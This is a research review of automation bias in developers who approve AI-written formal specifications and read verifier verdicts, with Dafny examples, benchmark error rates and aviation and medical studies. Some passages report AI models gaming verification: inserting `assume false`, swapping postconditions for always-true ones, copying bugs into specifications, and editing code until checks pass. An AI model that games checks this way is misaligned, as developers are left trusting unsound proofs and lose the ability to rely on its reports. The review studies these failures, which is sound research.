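# Automation bias in developers who check AI-written specifications and verifier results

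## What is a developer asked to judge when a verifier checks AI-written code?

Vibe coding is building software by conversing with a large language model while reading little or none of the code it writes. The developer describes what the program should do, runs the result, describes what went wrong, and repeats until the program behaves. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term in February 2025, and others have since used it more broadly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 sources and found that they differ on how much reading the practice involves. The minimum definition requires only that the developer state intent in natural language and steer the model through further turns. From here on, the term has Karpathy's stricter sense, in which the developer also mostly skips the code and judges it by what it does. *A Survey of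 Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shift from understanding code line by line to observing outcomes.

Running a program shows how it behaves on the inputs someone tried, whereas formal verification aims to cover every permitted input. It needs a specification, which formally states what the program must do, and a verifier, a tool that tries to prove that the code meets the specification on all of those inputs. For a single function, the specification usually consists of a precondition, which defines the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes the specification, which describes what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it, either by tests on finitely many inputs or by a proof that covers all permitted inputs.

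Many experiments in this field use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The preconditions and postconditions sit next to the code, Dafny translates everything into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Dafny's beginner's guide notes that the tool proves that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course". A programmer who writes the annotations by hand presumably knows what they were meant to express. When a language model writes both the code and the specification, somebody still has to decide whether the specification is the right one.

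### The loop that Mitchell and Shaaban propose

Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, a workshop paper from October 2025, give that job to the developer. Their worry is drift. Over a long session the developer's requests pile up, some contradict others, and the model tends to obey the latest command at the expense of consistency. Their remedy is a "side-car", a system that runs beside the coding agent and works roughly like this:

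1. A language model turns the developer's intent, stated or implied, into specifications that a tool can check.
2. The system presents each specification in natural language, with an explanation of its effect on the codebase. The developer approves it, rejects it or requests changes.
3. A tool checks the code against the chosen specifications. The system prefers light, fast checks where they will do.
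4. Failures go back to the model, which revises the code. The developer can approve or reject the revision.
5. If satisfying a specification takes too long, the developer may relax it to a soft constraint, which still steers the model but no longer binds the code.

The prototype is much smaller than the proposal. It handles TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, and plugs into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model fills in one of four specification templates, and the prototype then runs some syntactic tests and checks whether the code compiles. Mitchell and Shaaban try it on a small example shop in which an order can be pending, paid, shipped or cancelled. The model had added the last two statuses in later edits, which left two bugs. The display had no badge for shipped orders, and the order-processing function had no action for cancelled ones, so the screen could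 show a cancellation that never happened. One template requires the code to handle every status. The prototype flagged and fixed both bugs by inserting guard lines that make the compiler reject a missing case.

That check establishes only that a case exists for each status, not that the case does the right thing, so it falls well short of proving a postcondition. Mitchell and Shaaban also report no user study. The closest they come is citing earlier work in which taking part in verification raised users' trust, but greater trust does not imply better judgement. Their paper is direct evidence of what a developer would have to decide, but it does not measure how well developers would decide it.

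Other designs call for human judgement at a different stage. In *VibeContract*, Wang (2026) has the AI model write preconditions and postconditions, which the developer validates before the model writes any code. FORGE, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), turns every verifier failure into a correction prompt for the AI model, and the developer never has to read a formal model. All 15 of their runs, on three robot-control programs, ended in fully verified code. FORGE still relies on human judgement for its requirements, which Wei and colleagues wrote themselves, between 23 and 81 per program.

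### One function, four verdicts

Take a function that receives a list of whole numbers and returns the largest. *Loop invariants* (2012), a study of textbook algorithms, gives this routine the precondition that the list is not empty, since an empty list has no largest number. The full postcondition has two halves. For a list *a* of length *n* and a result *m*:

- *m* ≥ *a*[*j*] for every position *j* from 0 to *n* − 1 (the result is at least as large as every element);
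- *m* = *a*[*k*] for some position *k* from 0 to *n* − 1 (the result is in the list).

Correct code sets *m* to the first element, checks the rest in turn, and replaces *m* whenever it finds a larger element. A common mistake is to start *m* at 0 instead. Both versions return the same result for any list with at least one element that is 0 or greater. On [−7, −2, −5], the correct code returns −2 and the faulty code returns 0.

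**A weak specification passes wrong code.** Suppose the model wrote only the first half of the postcondition, and the code starts from 0. The verifier passes it, and the proof is valid because 0 is at least as large as −7, −2 and −5. A function that added up the numbers while ignoring their minus signs would meet the same specification. This is a weak specification, one that wrong programs can also satisfy. The bug it lets through is a silent defect, a fault that passes all the checks the developer is shown.

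The half-specification doesn't look wrong at a glance. A Dafny exercise in the online course material *Setup & Installation* poses the maximum problem with exactly that condition, *m* at least as large as every element, though the exercise is there to teach something else. Lahiri gives a similar case from research, in which GPT-4 specified a function that returns the elements common to two lists. The specification required that everything in the result occur in both lists and that nothing repeat. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although an empty result satisfies it whatever the two lists contain.

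**Wrong code fails the full specification.** With the second half of the specification restored, the proof fails for the code that starts from 0, because on an all-negative list the result is not in the list. The developer sees a less helpful explanation. *DafnyBench* (2024), a collection of verification problems for language models, prints a typical message: "a postcondition could not be proved on this return path", with line numbers for the return and the postcondition. The message does not include an all-negative list as an example. Dafny can produce a concrete counterexample for some failures, but not all.

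**Correct code can fail an over-strict specification.** *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) states that a specification may certify an incorrect program if it is too weak and reject a correct one if it is too strong. For example, a model might specify that a function for finding the largest number in a list must return a number "strictly larger than every element" when it should have written "at least as large as". The correct code then fails, since the largest number is not larger than itself. If the specification also requires the result to be in the list, no program can satisfy it. If it doesn't, a program that wrongly returns the largest number plus one can pass, so a model told to edit the code until the verifier passes can succeed by breaking the function.

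**Correct code fails for want of a loop invariant.** Here both the code and the postcondition are right. The verifier does not run the loop, because the list could have any length. It reasons instead from a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. For the largest-number function the invariant is that, after the code has examined the first *i* elements, *m* is at least as large as each of them and equal to one of them. A repair prompt in *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, lists the three conditions an invariant must meet, and this one meets them:

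- It holds on entry. At that point *i* is 1 and *m* is the first element.
- Each pass preserves it. Either the next element is no larger than *m* and *m* stays, or it is larger and *m* takes its value.
- Together with the fact that the loop has ended, it implies the postcondition. At the end *i* equals *n*, so "the first *i* elements" is the whole list.

Without the invariant, Dafny has no information about *m* when the loop finishes, so it cannot verify the postcondition, even though the program runs correctly. A verification failure on code that does what the developer wants is a false alarm, as is the failure under the over-strict specification.

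Verification can fail even when the developer supplies the right invariant. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) includes code by Anthropic's model Claude with correctly written specifications that Dafny cannot verify; in one example, two ways of writing the same precondition get different results. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025) describes a proof that succeeded only after someone added an assertion that requires nothing new of the program but gives the solver an intermediate step. It attributes many unexpected problems to quirks of the tools rather than to deep difficulty in the reasoning.

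### Why a failure is harder to read than a pass

| Code | Specification | Verdict | What ought to change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts from 0 | At least as large as every element | Pass | The specification, then the code |
| Starts from 0 | Full postcondition | Failure | The code |
| Correct | Strictly larger than every element | Failure | The specification |
| Correct | Full postcondition, no loop invariant | Failure | The invariant only |

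A verifier is sound if it never passes code that breaks the specification. A misleading pass from a sound verifier must therefore come from outside the proof, mainly from the specification or the assumptions behind it. Preconditions are such assumptions. With the precondition "the list contains a number of 0 or more" added to the full specification, the verifier correctly passes the code that starts from 0, but the proof does not cover the lists on which that code goes wrong. *DafnyBench* shows a program in which a language model added a cruder assumption, the line `assume false`. This line tells the verifier to treat a falsehood as true, and anything can be proved from a falsehood. The verifier still reports "3 verified, 0 errors", as it would for a proof without that line.

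In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Faria (2017) quotes a study of large verified systems. The investigators spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. They did find bugs in the specification, in the layer connecting verified code to everything else, and in auxiliary tools. The result applies only loosely to a vibe coder's project, because verification experts built those systems and their specifications are probably better than a vibe coder's.

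A proof can fail for reasons unrelated to the program, so a failure doesn't show that the program is wrong. *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) lists five possibilities: the program, the specification or the proof of a supporting lemma may be wrong, the verifier may need more information, or the solver may have hit its limits. *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) sorts the causes into three groups, each with its own remedy. If the code and specification disagree, the engineer has to correct one of them. If the contract of a loop or called function is too weak, for example because an invariant is missing, the engineer strengthens it. If the prover is not powerful enough, the engineer adds lemmas, tries another prover or builds the proof by hand with a proof assistant.

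Telling the groups apart is the hard part. Petiot and colleagues take a short, fully proved C program and consider four separate mistakes: omitting a precondition, adding 2 where the code should add 1, describing too loosely what a loop may modify, and omitting a lemma. The first two are disagreements between code and specification, the third is a weak contract, and the fourth is a limit of the prover. In all four cases, the proof fails at one or both of the same two places in the program. Without more information, an engineer has to try the explanations one by one, and a wrong guess wastes effort because adding lemmas can't fix code that contradicts its specification. Petiot and colleagues argue from a worked example and did not observe engineers, but the ambiguity is in the tool's output, so anyone reading that output would face it.

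AI assistance complicates this judgment because the specification may change. Besides its prompt for missing invariants, *SkillForge* has a repair prompt for failures that it attributes to a weak specification. That prompt tells the model to leave the function body unchanged, add preconditions, and adjust the postconditions so that they become provable. It also requires the model to stay consistent with the original description, a sensible safeguard that again relies on the model's own interpretation of that description. For example, a precondition that excludes all-negative lists would turn the true alarm in the second row of the table into a pass.

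### The developer's three decisions

The developer first has to approve the specification. Tools can help, but Lahiri argues that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Approving specifications without checking them is unsafe, since the best model that Agarwal and colleagues tested wrote faithful ones for 77.8% of programming problems. Even small specifications need careful reading. In Wang's demonstration, a model writes eight conditions for creating a bank account, and Wang reports checking all of them by hand. One precondition, as printed, restricts the balance already stored in the new account, when the aim was evidently to restrict the balance passed in. A new numeric field in Java starts at 0, so the condition as written always holds. The error may be only a slip in the table, and the generated code does test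 the right value.

The developer next has to interpret a pass. The proof shows that the code meets the specification, but the developer still has to judge which inputs the precondition allows, which assumptions the proof relies on, and what behavior the postcondition leaves unspecified.

The last task is adjudication, which means deciding what caused a verifier failure and what should change. In Mitchell and Shaaban's loop, the developer may adjudicate without noticing, by accepting the model's revision or by relaxing a specification that is blocking verification. Relaxing "the result is in the list" removes the only condition that exposed the bug, while relaxing "strictly larger than every element" does little damage.

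Psychologists who study pilots, clinicians and other users of automated aids use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated system's output in place of one's own search for evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes in full a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the developer sees code pass the half-specification and ships a function that returns 0 for a week of frost. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, the developer sees correct code fail the over-strict specification, orders a fix, and receives code that returns the largest number plus one.

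Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. A developer who has read forty sound specifications and only glances at the forty-first may be complacent or may be spending time sensibly, depending on how often the model's specifications are wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats complacency as overlapping with automation bias, with attention central to both. Neither term comes from studies of people approving postconditions, so applying them to developers is an analogy that experiments with programmers have to test.

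## How often are AI-written specifications and verifier verdicts misleading?

Whether a quick glance at a specification is complacent depends on the error rate, so that rate has to be established before asking whether developers catch the errors. The relevant studies examine the output of AI models and don't observe developers at work. Almost all use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, so their error rates may differ from those in everyday projects.

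### Specifications for real bug reports

The most realistic figures are based on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents that pairs each of 500 real issues in Python projects with hidden tests that a fix has to pass. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification to each issue, and a proof that a correct fix meets it. One issue concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram. Its specification has the same two halves as the largest-number postcondition: every point lies inside the plotted box, and each side of the box touches some point. Language models wrote these reference specifications too, but they could see the accepted fix, and Ma and colleagues kept only the specifications that passed a long series of checks.

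Claude Opus 4.8 first worked on the 500 issues with no specification, and its patches passed the hidden tests for 425 of them (85.0%). Language models acting as auditors then searched for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the accepted fix. They overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, nearly a third, which lowered the success rate to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe this 26.8-point drop as about a quarter of the test-passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 issues. The real share of silent defects could be lower, because some of the differences may be ones no user would mind, or higher, because the auditors may have missed others.

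Supplying a correct specification raised the share of issues the agent resolved to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on which of three verifiers it used. Part of the gain came from learning which functions needed fixing, since giving the agent only the location raised the rate to 88.2%. When the agent had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6%, no real improvement on working without a verifier. A stricter run, which also required a completed proof and a match between the proved code and the patch, changed the rates by at most 1.6 points. The agent could prove nearly all of its working fixes against its own specifications, but doing so produced no extra working fixes.

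Ma and colleagues then tested the writing of specifications by itself. The agent saw only the issue and the repository, and three language-model auditors judged each result on five counts. Averaged over the three verifiers, 56% of the specifications passed on all five. The failures were lopsided:

| What the specification has to do | Share that failed |
| --- | --- |
| Cover all the behaviour that the issue asks for | 42.5% |
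| Allow correct code to pass | 13.1% |
| Reject faulty versions of the functions it covers | 3.9% |
| Permit every input that the corrected code handles | 3.1% |
| Assume only true things about the unchanged code | 1.9% |

The conditions the agent wrote were mostly right, but it left out conditions on other functions that the issue also affected. The resulting specification is weak, though nothing in it looks wrong. In Mitchell and Shaaban's shop, for example, a specification requiring the display to handle every order status would be correct, but the order-processing function could still ignore cancellations. A developer could carefully check each written condition and still approve the specification.

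Specification quality was also associated with patch quality. Where the agent wrote both, 92.3% of the specifications for unresolved issues failed the audit, against 50.5% of those for resolved issues, and the auditors had not seen the patches. Given the resolution rate of about 85%, this implies that roughly 3% of patches were unresolved when the specification passed the audit and roughly 25% when it failed. Judging the specification accurately would therefore help developers judge the patch. These figures all depend on the auditors' verdicts, which Ma and colleagues call evidence rather than proof.

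### How the rate depends on the size of the task

*PostcondBench* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses single methods from ordinary software, which are closer to what a developer might review in one sitting. It contains 420 methods, averaging about 30 lines, from 121 open-source Python and Java projects. Zhang and Zhai count a set of postconditions as correct if the real method satisfies it in all of its tests, and as complete if the set also rejects all of about two dozen deliberately broken versions of the method. In a single attempt, GPT-5 wrote correct postconditions 48% of the time and complete ones 26% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correct ones 63% of the time and complete ones 21% of the time, so two thirds of its correct sets failed to reject at least one broken version.

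Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 of these gaps by hand. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for instance by fixing only its type or a coarse range. When Claude was given only the code, its share of complete postconditions fell from 39% for methods under 20 lines to 8% for methods of 40 lines or more. The models date from 2025 and had no verifier to correct them, so the absolute rates are probably better now.

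AI-written specifications are wrong much less often on very small tasks. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short problems for the proof assistant Lean. They judged the human-written reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for up to 98.8% of the problems, counting a problem as a success if any of several attempts was valid. The agents judged the validity of their own specifications, and Sosso and colleagues inspected the results. The error rate for AI-written specifications therefore ranges from a few per cent on a textbook function to more than 40% on a repository issue, so a single overall rate would be misleading.

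A specification for even a tiny function can be both too weak and too restrictive. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows one that a model wrote for a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition covers only lowercase input and requires only that the result be some capital letter, so it would allow the function to turn "a" into "Q". The precondition excludes characters such as "+" that the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted this specification, as it also accepts an empty one.

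### What "verified" covers

A pass can mean very different things depending on what the verifier had to prove. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three levels:

1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The proof refers to the specification. In their Dafny check, at least one postcondition on the code must name a definition from the separate specification file.
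3. The specification captures what the user wanted.

Their example is the largest-number function. In one version, the specification file contains a good definition of "maximum", but the method has no postcondition, so Dafny accepts whatever the method returns. In another, the postcondition uses the definition, but the definition requires only that the result be 0 or more. The method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and still passes the first two levels.

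Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all.

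Vempaty and colleagues caution against reading too much into those two figures. A meaningful postcondition written out in full beside the code can fail their check, while a named definition that is always true can pass it. Li and colleagues did not build their pipeline to state postconditions. The example in its prompt has expected outputs instead, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Dafny does prove more modest properties, such as that the program terminates. The mistake is to use the acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

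How much that matters depends on how good the code is anyway. On HumanEval 92.6% of the attempts passed the basic tests, so someone who took acceptance for correctness would seldom have come to grief. LiveCodeBench, a harder set, is another story. Dafny accepted 9,731 of 10,550 programs and only 5,819 passed the tests, which means that at least four in ten accepted programs did not. (A few hundred of those never reached the tests, because of trouble with compiling or with the test set-up.)

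Vempaty and colleagues also have their own pipeline, which rejects any program that fails the second level. They used it to produce Rust code for two benchmarks and counted only programs in which every component had a proof. On the first benchmark, 124 of 1,080 such programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. These totals don't separate the possible causes. A weak specification is the obvious explanation, but a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust or a mistake in the tests would produce the same result. The cause hardly matters to a developer who has just seen one of these programs pass verification, since the program may still fail the benchmark's tests.

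On the second Rust benchmark, only 40.7% of the 1,316 programs that had both verified and passed the tests also passed a stricter check of their specifications. This check compares the precondition with a reference and turns the postcondition into runnable code to see whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. The other programs may well work correctly now, but their specifications would be poor protection against a later edit that broke them.

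Proofs can also pass because of tricks like the `assume false` line in *DafnyBench*. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found several such tricks when they tested models on generating code from given specifications, including replacing postconditions with one that is always true. They screened for these tricks automatically and found no further cheating when they inspected a small sample of successes by hand. In that sample, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

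*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with similar prohibitions, including one against deleting test assertions. A search of the program text can find most of these tricks, so looking for them by hand is a poor use of a developer's attention. False assumptions about existing code are harder to find because somebody has to run that code to expose them, but they were the rarest fault in *SWE-Proof*.

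The 300 test problems in *AuXSpec* (2026) contained 14 specification errors. In 9 of those cases, a proof of the wrong statement had already succeeded, and only a later human review found the mistake.

### Failures on code that is right

Verification can fail on correct code because a model wrote faulty annotations. The verifier VeriFast tracks, among other things, which part of a C program owns each piece of memory. It needs many helper annotations, such as 34 lines for a 16-line function that appends an item to a list. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three models supply the missing annotations for 303 C functions. Of the 2,727 results, 31.4% verified.

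Fan and colleagues then repaired 354 failing results by hand until each one verified, logging 1,652 errors. Syntax and type errors made up 23%. In another 71%, the logic was sound but the annotations lacked something VeriFast needed, such as an instruction to unfold a definition whose consequences are obvious to a human reader. Only 6% involved faulty or insufficient logic. Of all the errors, 55, or about 3%, required a change to the C code. They add that the messages for memory-related failures often do not identify the root cause.

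The result shows that when correct code fails to verify, the reason usually lies in the proof annotations. It does not show that 94% of all verifier failures are false alarms, because the experiment started from programs that were known to verify and so contained few real bugs. The sample also favoured functions on which the models had done badly, and the models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) are old. Measuring how well a verifier failure distinguishes incorrect code from correct code would require a sample with both.

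In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues supply both. They took 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each model saw the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was right, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C to check. These are the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models on correct code:

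| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 500 | 903 |
| Specification well formed | 384 | 727 |
| Verification passed | 126 | 33 |
| Verification failed or timed out | 258 | 694 |

Among programs with a well-formed specification, 95% of the incorrect ones failed verification, but so did 67% of the correct ones. If 85% of a developer's programs are correct and these rates apply, a program that fails verification has about a 20% chance of being incorrect, compared with 15% before verification. A program that passes has about a 2% chance of being incorrect. So in this setting a failure provides very little information, much less than a pass, even though it is the result that developers have to act on.

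Some of the alarms on incorrect programs were misleading too. Wang and colleagues could confirm that a specification was faithful to the requirement for only 26% of the incorrect programs. Many of the others failed for an unrelated reason or were too complicated for the method to classify. A developer who relied on the stated cause of such a failure might well fix the wrong thing.

In 27 of the 33 false passes, the specification had copied the program's bug, and in the other 6 it was simply too weak. Across all three models, 111 of 185 false passes involved copied bugs. One of the correct programs shows how copying the code can make the proof easier. It counts the cells in a diamond that grows by one ring at each step, using the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 defined the count ring by ring, as the requirement does, and the verifier could not prove that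 the formula agrees. Given only the code, the model copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof went through at once. A wrong formula copied this way would also have passed. Over the 500 correct programs, hiding the requirement raised the number of passes from 126 to 183.

Feeding verifier errors back to the model, as most agents now do, removes many false alarms before a developer sees them. In the Dafny experiments of Faria and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that verified for about half of 110 small programs at the first attempt and for 98.2% after repeated repairs. Those programs were already correct and came with test assertions that the specification had to satisfy. On the incorrect contest programs, repair did not help GPT-5.5. The number of faithful specifications fell from 256 to 251, and later rounds sometimes moved the specification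 towards the faulty code, which removes a correct warning and leaves the bug in place.

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and limited each proof to 30 seconds, so current agents should raise fewer false alarms than the paper's table shows. They also report a comparison that reflects poorly on the whole approach. When GPT-5.5 reasoned about a subset of the same programs in ordinary language, without a verifier, it accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and only 6.4% of the incorrect ones.

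### From benchmarks to daily work

None of these experiments used specifications from developers' daily work, and field data on error rates are missing. The closest to practice is an online banking case study in Farchi's *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026). Farchi wrote specifications in a mixture of English and light mathematics, and an AI model reviewed them for ambiguity, drafted proofs and generated the program. The proofs cover only the specification. Farchi states that the AI is relied on to make the code follow it, and the study doesn't report how often that step fails.

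Several differences suggest that daily work is harder than the benchmarks. The 500 issues in *SWE-Proof* need changes to two functions and 14 lines on average. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to a second set of issues, the averages were nine functions and 146 lines, and none of the three verifiers could handle 22 of the 266 tasks because the change did not affect anything that a precondition or postcondition can express. A vibe coder's request is also likely to be vaguer than a bug report selected for a benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found 13 problem descriptions in CLEVER with a second defensible reading that differed from the reference, even though the benchmark's descriptions are short and fairly careful, and a real project has no reference to compare with.

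## What does research on alarms and decision aids predict?

Benchmarks show how many errors reach the developer. Whether the developer catches them depends on how people respond to a machine's answer. Psychologists have studied this for more than forty years in pilots, plant operators and doctors, and more often in students doing simplified versions of those jobs. None of the experiments below involved programmers, so they apply to developers only by analogy, but they yield predictions specific enough to test in experiments on programming.

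### Trusting an aid that is usually right

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had a constant detection rate were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had a variable rate. When monitoring the system was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

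A developer who reads specifications from the same model every day is closer to the constant condition, and probably has other work to do at the same time.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at points along a map and watched four gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and displayed instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

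Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith is a poor explanation for their automation bias. They gave 88.7 correct responses out of 100 with the aid, compared with 83.7 without it. By subtraction, they gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates held for aids of any quality, the net benefit would disappear once the aid was wrong about one time in five. This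 estimate is rough because people would presumably behave differently with a worse aid, but it shows how automation bias can coexist with a net benefit.

Professional pilots also show automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. A survey asking developers how carefully they check specifications would therefore be weak evidence of how carefully they actually check them.

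The leading explanation for missed automation errors is attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that people with several tasks attend more to the ones they do by hand than to the one the machine is handling. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) adds that in eye-tracking studies, operators who missed the automation's errors looked at its display less. Operators still missed errors when the display was moved to the centre of the screen, so where people look cannot fully explain the misses. The review also notes that neglecting a highly reliable aid may be a rational use of time. For a vibe coder, the manual task is composing the next request or attending to a second agent, which takes attention away from the specification waiting for approval.

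Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. The operator gets no routine practice but must step in during a rare crisis, so automation increases the need for training. Coding agents divide the work in much the same way. The model fixes the easy verifier failures and leaves the developer the ones it could not fix, in code the developer has hardly read. However, Bainbridge's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it gives no estimate of how fast a programmer's skill would fade.

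### Medical students and wrong alerts

The closest parallel to a developer using a verifier is a doctor using prescribing software. The software either accepts the doctor's order without comment or shows a specific warning, and the doctor can then look the matter up. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built a simulated prescribing system and tested 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees.

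Each student worked through nine patient cases, each with a short history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. In every case, one prescription was clearly dangerous for that patient and the others were clearly safe. In three cases the software did no checking, and the students knew it. In another three it flagged only the dangerous prescription. In the remaining three it missed the dangerous prescription and flagged a safe one. A student who received an alert could remove the medicine or override the alert with a reason, and could open a standard drug reference directly from the alert. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told the students always to double-check and to trust the reference if it conflicted with an alert.

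| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous prescription missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine withheld | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students followed between 60% and 69% of the false alerts, depending on the type of case. The figures of 52% to 66% in Lyell and colleagues' abstract are percentage-point increases over the cases without alerts. Neither a longer list of medicines nor an interruption clearly affected automation bias.

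Students missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions even without software, so automation bias accounts for only about 29 of the 78 percentage points in the top right cell. The rest comes from the difficulty of the task. An experiment that shows developers approving bad specifications can't separate these two causes unless it includes a group that judges the specifications unaided.

Every wrong-alert case paired a false alert with a danger the software did not flag. Some students may have dealt with the alert, assumed they had found the problem, and stopped looking. The experiment cannot distinguish this from simply trusting the software to flag any danger. A developer could similarly spend an hour on a missing loop invariant in one function and overlook a weak specification that lets wrong code pass verification in the next.

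The software was also far less accurate than described, and was wrong in half of the cases in which it was switched on. With only six cases, the students had little chance to discover this, so the experiment is a better guide to how developers treat a verifier at first than after they have used it a hundred times.

Students who overrode a false alert often cited the drug reference in their typed reasons, so checking did help some of them. Those who overrode a correct alert tended to write that the patient regularly took the medicine, or to name the condition it was meant to treat. But Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". So a record that a developer opened a specification and scrolled to the end would not show that the developer understood it.

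### When the alarm sounds, and when it doesn't

Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warning systems, separated two ways of depending on an alarm. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the alarm is silent, and compliance is responding when it sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) explains that different errors reduce each one. After an alarm misses real problems, people rely on it less and monitor the situation more closely themselves. After many false alarms, people comply less. They spend time verifying each alarm before they act, or they stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

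The distinction between reliance and compliance suits verifiers well because most of their errors are false alarms. Engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, since a missed emergency does more harm than a needless alert. A sound verifier is an extreme case because it reports a failure whenever it cannot complete the proof. Its passes should therefore keep the developer's reliance high, even when the specification is weak and the pass means little, while its failure reports should reduce compliance.

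The second problem gets worse as code improves. At the Frama-C failure rates that Wang, Chen and colleagues measured, raising the share of correct programs from 85% to 95% would lower the share of failures that point to an incorrect program from about 20% to about 7%.

People may stop heeding warnings when some of them are false. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reports two experiments with dashcam videos. In one, 46 drivers had to say on which side of the road a hazard appeared. Every clip contained a hazard, so the warning beep that accompanied most clips in one block was sometimes missing but never false. It made the drivers faster, by roughly 400 milliseconds when it came early. In the other experiment, half of the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false. The beep, or its absence, was right on 80% of clips for one group of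 drivers and on 50% for another. When a hazard was present, the warnings did not change speed or accuracy in either group.

Making one warning in five false appeared to remove the benefit of warnings, and making them much less reliable had no further effect. But these drivers found the hazard about 93% of the time anyway, so they had little to gain from warnings. Hazards were also rarer than in the first experiment, so the false alarms were not the only change. Some other driving studies found that drivers complied less with alarms that were often false, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In several simulators, drivers braked sooner with warnings that were false more than a fifth of the time than with no warnings.

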